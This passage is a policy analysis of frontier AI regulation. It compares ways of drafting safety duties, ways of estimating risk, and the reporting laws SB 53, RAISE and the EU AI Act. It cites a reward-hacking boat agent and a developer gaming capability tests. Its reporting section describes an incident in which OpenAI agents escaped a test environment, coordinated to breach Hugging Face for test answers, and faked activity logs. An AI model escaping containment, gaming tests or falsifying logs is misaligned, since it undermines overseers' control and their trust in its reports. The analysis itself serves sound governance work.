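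*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for process-based regulation of AI. Its reason, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for fixed prescriptions. This is convincing for AI as a whole, which includes hospital software and chatbots, but less so for frontier developers, who are few and build their models in broadly similar ways. However, their technology changes so fast that a prescribed test might suit all of them one spring and none of them the next. That speed is a reason to prefer process-based duties, though action-based duties could also work if someone could update them quickly enough.

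### One duty drafted three ways

Suppose lawmakers want developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An action-based version might run:

> Before first using or releasing a covered model, the developer must ask it each of the 500 questions in Schedule A ten times and send every answer to the regulator. For this test, the developer must remove the model's training to refuse such questions.

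The developer runs a script. The inspector compares the log with the schedule and repeats a sample of the questions on the same model. The inspector doesn't need to know any biology to do this once an expert has written the list of questions and the answers.

A developer could technically meet this duty by training the model to fail those 500 questions while leaving closely related knowledge intact. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, as an example of a company gaming a rule. Even an honest developer could comply without making anyone safer, because the questions may be out of date and the draft doesn't require the developer to act on a bad score.

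A result-based version avoids that last problem:

> A developer must not release a covered model if, in a controlled trial, people without biological training do the tasks on the regulator's sealed list significantly better with the model than with a search engine.

Here the developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or block suspicious users. The inspector has to measure the result, which requires keeping the tasks secret, recruiting volunteers and getting access to the version that customers will use. This measurement is still a proxy for the harm. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes rules aimed at one pathway to a harm from rules aimed at the harm itself, and the second kind would penalise a developer only after an epidemic had begun.

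The word "significantly" creates a loophole in this draft. Suppose 20 per cent of beginners complete the tasks with a search engine and 40 per cent do so with the model. Under the usual test for statistical significance, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss that difference about four times in ten. A developer could therefore run a small trial and truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

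Lawmakers could reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model raises the success rate by less than five percentage points. A small trial would then make the developer less likely to pass. But even if the model gave no help, the developer would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. This is the kind of result that Coglianese and Lazer describe as costly to measure.

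The process-based version asks for more thought:

> The developer must list the ways a covered model could help someone make a biological weapon, test the model for each, and state in advance which results would stop its use. The developer must follow this plan and revise it whenever the model's weights change.

The developer hires biologists, draws up a list of routes to a weapon and designs tests that suit its own model. An inspector checks whether the list leaves out a route that other experts would include, whether the testers made a real effort to elicit the model's abilities, and whether staff followed the plan. The inspector needs biologists, access to the model and the right to question employees.

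A company could formally comply with this draft by having a consultant write a 200-page document that none of its staff read. The tests could use weak prompts, and the plan could set the stopping point so high that no model would reach it.

The drafts have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them. The law could rely mainly on the process-based duty, with a short list of compulsory questions as a minimum. The regulator could also occasionally run its own small sealed test. If a model passed all its developer's tests but then did well on the sealed tasks, the inspector would have reason to examine the plan more closely.

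### When the wording and the purpose come apart

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by Winter and Bullock from the Institute for Law and AI, studies laws that fail because they rely on a bad proxy. It takes the word "misspecification" from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for its place in the race. The agent learned to score more by driving in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course, even though it crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire.

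Winter and Bullock give the example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is too broad, because it also keeps out electric cars. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is too narrow, because people can still bring portable speakers. They accept some mismatch between a rule and its purpose so that people can follow the rule easily.

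American export controls on supercomputers show how a proxy can fail over time. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It used speed as the proxy, and in 1991 it set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 million theoretical operations per second. This worked at first, but commercial computers made outside the United States soon got much faster, so the controls stopped American companies from selling machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere.

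The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. That was more than a 400-fold increase in nine years, but it wasn't enough, because engineers had learned in the late 1990s to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone who could buy enough uncontrolled machines could exceed any limit. The government still kept the measure until 2006. By Winter and Bullock's count, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

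More careful drafting in 1991 would probably not have prevented this, since the definition suited the computers of the time. The definition in Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was wrong from the start. It covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. A drafter can catch Nevada's kind of mistake by checking the definition against existing products, but only later revision can fix a proxy that has become outdated. Winter and Bullock expect thresholds based on training compute to become outdated in much the same way.

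### Purpose clauses, updates and expiry dates

Their simplest advice is to avoid proxies where a direct command is enough. For example, the Sherman Act, the basis of American antitrust law, declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. Where a law needs a proxy, they suggest identifying it as one and stating the law's purpose in the text. This purpose clause can also direct courts to interpret every provision in light of it. Even judges who keep strictly to the text would then have to consider the purpose, because it is part of the text.

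Winter and Bullock concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A purpose clause can help a judge interpret an unclear word, but it probably can't override an exception that the legislature spelled out, as another of their cases suggests. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording equipment, but its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the wording anyway.

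They also recommend regularly reviewing whether a rule still serves its purpose, but note that American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality. SB 53's annual review of its definitions has a further weakness, because the legislature still has to act on its recommendations.

Agencies can usually move faster than legislatures. American federal agencies normally have to consult the public and then wait 30 days before a regulation takes effect, but they can sometimes avoid the delay. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its products to stay within the limits. The department closed that gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect in less than a week. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she would control any chip redesigned around the limit "the very next day", but the 2023 rule had come a year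 after the original restrictions, which is quick for a regulation but slow for frontier AI. Schuett and colleagues' second question therefore has a fairly clear answer here: the statute should contain the duty, and an agency should keep the list of tests.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law on a set day unless the legislature renews it. Winter and Bullock don't discuss expiry dates, but the supercomputer controls are a good argument for them. Officials could leave an obsolete measure in place for years because nothing forced them to decide whether to keep it, as an expiry date would have. But opponents of a law could then end it just by blocking its renewal. A company might also put off an expensive precaution if the duty to take it seemed likely to lapse within the year.

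Lawmakers can avoid most of this by putting an expiry date on the detailed requirements only. In the biological example, the 500 questions could lapse after twelve months unless the regulator renewed or replaced them. The statute would still require testing, and until the regulator issued a new list, the developer would have to rely on its own plan, which inspectors could challenge.

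## How can anyone tell whether a rule would reduce risk?

A company can comply fully with a well-drafted duty without becoming any safer. Lawmakers therefore need a way to judge whether the conduct they require makes harm less likely, and their judgment will depend partly on what they measure.

### Effort, conduct, condition and outcome

A law can measure a developer's effort, such as the money it spends on safety; its conduct, such as whether it ran the required tests; the condition of a model, such as whether it resists misuse; or outcomes, such as the number of people harmed.

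Lawmakers care about outcomes, and for common harms outcomes are the best measure of whether a law works. A city that lowers a speed limit can count road deaths the following year. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and a law halves that chance. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the law worked. It wouldn't show that the risk was low either, because ten years without a catastrophe are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with an annual risk as high as 26 per cent.

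A record without accidents can also make people careless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an essay from February 2025, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, which ended in the 1986 explosion. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, points out that a regulator may likewise become more inclined to dismiss a risk after approving similar projects for years without an accident.

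Lawmakers could count smaller incidents instead, since these are common enough to compare from year to year. But they would have to assume that small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes. The count also depends on who reports. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which may reflect what got attention rather than what was most likely or most severe. A new reporting duty could double the count even if AI had become no more dangerous.

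Regulators can test a model without waiting for accidents, but the results are less closely linked to actual harm. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a test may comply when an attacker rewords them. Ziosi and colleagues report that one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Small differences in phrasing can also change test results.

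Conduct is easier to check, because an inspector mainly needs the developer's records. But a developer can keep complete records of a useless test, as the list of 500 biology questions illustrated. Effort is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because a developer could double its safety budget by moving existing engineers into a safety department without changing their work.

Lawmakers have to assume more links in the risk path when a measure is further from outcomes. If a law measures conduct, they need separate evidence that the conduct improves the model and that a better model prevents harm.

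### A simple estimate

Since nobody can observe the effect on catastrophes directly, lawmakers have to estimate it. A basic estimate has five inputs:

> net reduction = baseline probability × share of risk from covered actors × compliance rate × effectiveness of the conduct − added risk elsewhere

The baseline probability is the chance of the catastrophe without the rule. Effectiveness is the fraction of a developer's risk that the required conduct removes when the developer complies.

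Here is an example with invented numbers. Without the rule, the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The developers that the rule covers account for 80 per cent of that risk, and 70 per cent of them comply. The conduct that the rule requires removes 25 per cent of the risk from those that comply. The rule therefore removes 1 per cent × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.25, or 0.14 percentage points, of risk. It also adds 0.03 percentage points of risk elsewhere, so it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.11 percentage points overall.

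The annual risk therefore falls from 1 per cent to 0.89 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 9.6 to 8.6 per cent. The improvement is small even though the rule covers most of the risk and most companies obey it.

The table changes one invented input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Original value | Lower value → net reduction | Higher value → net reduction |
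| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline probability per year | 1% | 0.1% → −0.016 points | 5% → 0.67 points |
| Share of risk covered | 80% | 40% → 0.04 points | 100% → 0.145 points |
| Compliance rate | 70% | 35% → 0.04 points | 100% → 0.17 points |
| Effectiveness | 25% | 5% → −0.002 points | 50% → 0.25 points |
| Added risk elsewhere | 0.03 points | 0 → 0.14 points | 0.15 points → −0.01 points |

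Halving any of the four multiplied inputs cuts the net reduction by almost two-thirds, because the added risk stays the same. In three cases the rule slightly increases risk. The low-baseline case is a little too pessimistic, because the added risk would probably shrink along with the baseline. If it shrank in proportion, the rule would still reduce risk by 0.011 points.

The formula should also weight compliance by risk, because a simple count of companies will usually overstate how much the rule reduces risk. If 70 per cent of developers comply, but the rest are the reckless ones and account for half of the covered risk, the right figure is 50 per cent. The net reduction is then 0.07 points instead of 0.11.

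Real values for these inputs are hard to find. Experts disagree about the baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes some who think that the less well-evidenced risks, such as loss of control, are decades away and others who think that serious harm could come within months. The share of risk that a rule covers depends on what triggers the rule. If the trigger is a compute threshold, the share depends partly on how much research falls just under it.

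SB 53 doesn't require independent checks of compliance, which ought to be the easiest input to measure. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Any estimate of the law's compliance rate would therefore be mostly a guess.

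How well a safeguard works may be the input with the weakest evidence. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how often a valve or an alarm fails. Ziosi and colleagues describe the equivalent evidence for frontier AI as severely limited, because many safeguards are new and some have no sustained record in real use. Machine unlearning, for example, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but attackers can often bring it back. Lawmakers can look for better numbers in models of what slower research would achieve, or in studies of past rules on biological research, but neither measures how a new duty affects an AI company.

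It is easy to overlook the risks that a rule adds. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, made this point in comments on how federal agencies use AI. It wanted agencies to compare the risk a policy reduces with the risks it increases. A rule on AI research could push experiments to less careful companies or countries, a problem known as leakage. It could also delay tools that defend against attacks, or move safety researchers from experiments to paperwork.

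Because the inputs are so poor, the estimate is mainly useful for finding out what people disagree about. For example, two critics may both think the rule is useless but want different amendments, because one expects companies to cheat and the other thinks the tests don't work.

### What would justify the cost?

Break-even analysis calculates how large a rule's benefit would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose the rule in the example costs $2 billion a year (another invented number) in staff, computing power and delayed products. A reduction of 0.11 percentage points prevents 0.0011 catastrophes a year on average. The rule is therefore worth its cost if a catastrophe would do more than about $1.8 trillion of damage ($2 billion ÷ 0.0011). Farber gives $9 million as the value that American regulators placed on a statistical life in 2014, so $1.8 trillion corresponds to about 200,000 deaths.

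An official can solve the same arithmetic for whichever input is most uncertain. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a net reduction of 0.02 points is enough to cover the $2 billion. The conduct must also offset the 0.03 points of added risk, so it has to remove 0.05 points in total, which it does if it is about 9 per cent effective. An official who can't tell whether a safeguard is 25 or 40 per cent effective may still be fairly sure that the figure is above 9 per cent.

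The answer depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a single incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. If the typical catastrophe did $1 billion in damage, the rule in the example would prevent an average of $1.1 million in damage a year, at a cost of $2 billion. Only a much larger disaster would justify an expensive rule, and the rule's supporters should say which one they have in mind.

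The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, advocates break-even analysis for cases where benefits are hard to quantify. Farber doubts that it helps much in the hardest cases, because officials use it when they can't estimate a risk reliably, and their upper and lower limits for that risk may be unreliable too. Farber lists several biases that would distort those limits, including optimism, groupthink and a tendency to discount large losses that are even a short time away.

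He also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the catastrophe would cost $0.5 trillion and a 10 per cent chance that it would cost $50 trillion. An official who looked only at the likely cost would reject the rule, because $0.5 trillion is far below the $1.8 trillion needed to justify it. But the average cost is $5.45 trillion, three times the amount needed.

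### Cost-benefit analysis in government

Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that a 1993 executive order requires American federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the drafts. "Economically significant" rules include any with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). A federal rule binding every frontier developer could easily reach that figure.

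Making the regulator independent would no longer avoid this review. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), from OIRA's parent, the Office of Management and Budget, explains that historically independent agencies must now submit their drafts too. But the order applies only to agencies, so Congress and state legislatures can pass statutes without any such analysis.

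The European Commission prepares an impact assessment for proposals likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. Its staff compare several options with a baseline of no new action, but they don't have to convert every benefit into money. An internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks their work. The Commission assessed its proposal for the AI Act in 2021, but lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the assessment didn't cover the duties that now matter most for frontier developers.

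A full cost-benefit analysis needs a probability for the harm, an estimate of how much the rule would lower that probability, and a value for what the rule prevents. For AI research, no one can yet estimate the first two with confidence. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that can't be quantified. One alternative they mention is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, rather than a single forecast, and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them. The suitability of this method for frontier AI is largely untested.

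The law professor John McGinnis argues that there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replies that critics of precaution who rely on Sunstein have misread him. When a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety if regulators choose the least costly way to achieve it.

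McGinnis could be right that the benefits are "overwhelming", but the claim needs numbers to support it. If the rule in the example cost $200 billion a year in lost progress instead of $2 billion, a catastrophe would have to cost about $180 trillion to justify the rule, which is more than the world economy produces in a year at market prices. If the rule cost $200 million a year, the figure would be $180 billion. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the cost of lost progress, which nobody has measured.

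Official guidance can also determine whether analysts consider a catastrophe. When the Biden administration was revising its guidance in 2023, LawAI asked it to make clear that "important" and "likely" effects include very unlikely catastrophic threats. The Trump administration rescinded the revised guidance in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries set a maximum acceptable risk instead of comparing risks with benefits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A common principle is that operators must reduce risks between such limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

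A limit applies to the risk that remains, however much a rule has removed. The rule in the worked example would cut the estimated annual risk by 0.11 percentage points, but the remaining 0.89 per cent would still be 89 times a limit of one in 10,000.

To apply such a limit, a regulator must be able to estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and trace each failure forward to its possible results. They then combine the probabilities. Researchers have begun to adapt this approach to AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that divides an attack into steps and estimates how likely each step is to succeed without AI. It then uses test scores and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes those probabilities, and combines the results. Its developers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Loss of control over an AI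 system has no relevant history, so the estimates would come largely from expert opinion.

Developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. These are a proxy for risk, because they can show that a model is able to help with a weapon, but not how many people would try to build one or whether other safeguards would stop them. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. The Code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". These probably reflect the limits of the evidence, but they would make it hard for a court to decide when a developer had exceeded a threshold.

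In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers usually set their own thresholds, so the same test result could stop a release at one company and not at another.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't start an unauthorised training run. The supporting claims might be that the model has no access to the company's main computing cluster and that monitoring software would detect an attempt to get access. The evidence might be a list of the model's permissions and the results of staged break-in attempts. A reviewer can challenge each part, for instance by asking whether the model could persuade an employee to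 start the run.

Some researchers want developers to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable limit for as long as a model is in use. Companies have been less ambitious. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases for particular risks.

Engineers developed the method for mature technology, and it works best when they know nearly all the ways a system can fail. It is less useful when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Nobody has a complete list of hazards for frontier AI. A reviewer can check every claim in the document and still miss a failure that its writers never thought of. A long, well-organised document may also make everyone overconfident.

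A safety case is evidence about one system, so it doesn't show what a law achieves. A law that required safety cases would reduce risk only if reviewers rejected some of them, or if writing them led developers to fix problems they would otherwise have left. A regulator could get some idea of this by counting rejections and design changes.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at a stated baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers focus on it and ask whether AI models create risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. This comparison stops people from blaming a model for information that anyone could find in a library. European transport regulation uses a similar principle: a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

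Whether risk appears to fall depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Comparing each model with the last can hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose a company may release any model that is no more than 10 per cent riskier than its predecessor. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times its starting level, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

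Comparisons with competitors can have a similar effect. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer seeks to consider only "net new" outcomes, which nobody can currently bring about with existing tools at the same scale or cost. If a rival's model counts as an existing tool, the first company to release a model with a dangerous ability makes it easier for all the others to do the same. A law that uses marginal risk should therefore fix the baseline at a date or a level, so that it doesn't shift as competitors release new models.

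Measuring the difference can take a controlled trial as large and expensive as the one for biological weapons. Choosing a baseline is even harder for research inside AI companies. A search engine is a reasonable baseline for a chatbot that answers questions about viruses, but there is no such baseline for an AI that designs its own successor, because no earlier technology did that.

### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

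All of these tests need evidence that is missing, and people disagree about what follows from that. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until the marginal risks were understood. Narayanan and Kapoor went further and argued that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against.

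Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors gave the most careful version of this view in 2024. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for cheap or reversible measures. This is sensible advice about expensive measures, because a country loses benefits if it restricts a useful technology over a danger that turns out to be imaginary.

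*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and many of them have received money from the companies that regulation would affect. The essay also notes that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

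Those affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The essay's comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks. By 1965 the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking killed people. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is much thinner, so a person can honestly find it insufficient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also uses the tobacco and oil industries as examples but explicitly declines to assume that AI companies have the same motives.

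The essay's better argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, and process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing information. The essay lists 15 objectives for process rules, including registration of frontier models, records of computing power, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

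Many of these objectives require developers to keep written records. One reason to make this compulsory is that a voluntary system rewards the companies that look least closely for dangers. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because a document showing that a company knew of a problem can lose it a lawsuit. If every developer has to keep records, and courts can compare different developers' records, it becomes harder for a developer to defend itself by saying it didn't know about a danger.

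The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which recommends rules that generate evidence. The report also defines evidence broadly to include simulations and historical comparisons. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and no equally strong theory predicts what a frontier model will do.

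California put the idea into law with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the statute as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. It also reports that some risks have become real since the law passed, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to external databases. These incidents make it harder to argue that there is no evidence at all. They are still far less severe than mass casualties, so they should change the estimated risk of cyberattacks more than the estimated risk of extinction.

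### When is evidence worth paying for?

A rule that only produces evidence has almost no direct effect in the five-input estimate, because a report doesn't stop a model from doing anything. Its value comes from improving decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $3 trillion and lawmakers are considering the $2 billion rule from the worked example. They think there is a 50 per cent chance that the required conduct is 25 per cent effective and a 50 per cent chance that it does nothing.

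If the conduct works, the rule prevents an average of $3.3 billion in damage a year, for a net gain of $1.3 billion. If it doesn't work, the rule costs $2 billion and the added risk elsewhere costs another $0.9 billion, for a loss of $2.9 billion. The average of the two is a loss of $0.8 billion, so lawmakers who had to decide at once should reject the rule. If they could first find out whether the conduct works, they would adopt the rule only when it did, and gain an average of $0.65 billion a year. A reporting rule that gave them the answer for $20 million a year would be well worth the money, even though it would prevent no damage itself.

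This holds only if the evidence can change what lawmakers do and arrives before the catastrophe. If the legislature would reject the stricter rule whatever the reports contained, the reports would be useless for this purpose. If only the catastrophe itself would convince lawmakers, the evidence would arrive too late to prevent it.

Existing paperwork often fails to lead to action. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers document their models unevenly, and that the sections on limitations and evaluation are among those they most often leave incomplete. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to design documentation that reliably contributes to "meaningful and observable reduction of risks, rather than merely increasing transparency". They class this problem as a failure of implementation, meaning that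 people broadly agree on the goal but haven't made it work.

A statute could help by specifying in advance what must happen when a developer's records show a problem. For example, it could require a developer that reports two containment failures in a year to stop giving its models access to training systems until an outside assessor has checked the repair. An inspector could then compare how often containment failed before and after the repair. The failure rate would still be a proxy for catastrophic risk, but it would show whether a report had led to an observable change.

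## What do reporting and publication duties change?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require companies to publish documents and send reports to the state. Reports reduce risk only by changing what people do, and supporters of disclosure describe four ways this could happen.

A regulator that hears about a problem early may be able to stop it from spreading. If one company's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, the state could warn every other developer that runs it. California's legislators made this argument in the findings that open SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. Outsiders can also criticise what companies publish, and a company that compares badly with its rivals may find it harder to hire researchers. Publication can also make a promise enforceable, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework.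 And lawmakers should write better laws once they have several years of reports to draw on.

### What the three states require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who must comply | Who receives it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
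| Report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Law enforcement or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

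Brookings lists the topics a framework must cover, which include the company's use of recognised standards and independent assessments, its internal governance and its plans for responding to incidents. The company decides how demanding its commitments on each topic are. It may also black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if it gives a general reason and keeps the full text for five years.

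The public sees much less than the state does. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text on Sidley's website. Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary of incidents once a year, starting in 2027.

From January 2027, New York's amended Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's law also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and will require audits from 2028.

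All three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and the definition is so narrow that New York's deadline, though much stricter than California's, will rarely matter. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophe also counts, at SB 53's usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only other incident a developer has to report is a model deceiving it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer might therefore have no duty to tell any of the three states until someone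 was killed or injured.

### A breach that nobody had to report

The 2026 Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of this definition. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

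Nobody was physically hurt and the damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the breach in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators later found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The test was also designed to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It is harder to show that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

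That reading of the words is defensible, but it defeats the purpose of the report. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception or signalled a greater danger until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

LawAI recommends basing reports on events that a company can observe instead of on these judgments. A developer would have to report when a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack, or when someone gains access to unreleased weights, whether or not any harm follows. It would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting these events, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid reporting them would be to stop looking for them. LawAI would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model mainly responsible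 for the breach was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Under a broader duty, an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports could miss the serious one. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting a company that is still containing an incident send a short notice first and give the details later. It could report less urgent events at regular intervals.

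California would learn little even from a reportable incident. The developer only has to say when it happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use at the time, and give a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office can share what it receives with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and some state agencies, but LawAI finds that it can't share a report with other developers exposed to the same flaw. The argument that disclosure provides early warning therefore fails for the developers who most need the warning.

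The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could fill part of this gap, since they don't depend on an incident. But a developer only has to summarise the assessments it chooses to carry out, so the more thoroughly it assesses its internal models, the more it has to disclose.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Because SB 53 doesn't require routine inspections, a violation may go unnoticed unless an employee reports it. The law bars a developer from punishing a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must tell employees about these rights, and large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

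The final text of SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs training jobs and notices that an agent has faked its logs may not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the protection more broadly, as covering employees and contractors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

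California's general labour law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but probably not for reporting a danger that no law forbids. The general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois offer better protection because they also cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### The European duty and its borrowed definition

In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the type of harm.

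OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this was partly luck, because the duty to report depends on how a serious incident is defined. The notification therefore may not show that European law works better than California's.

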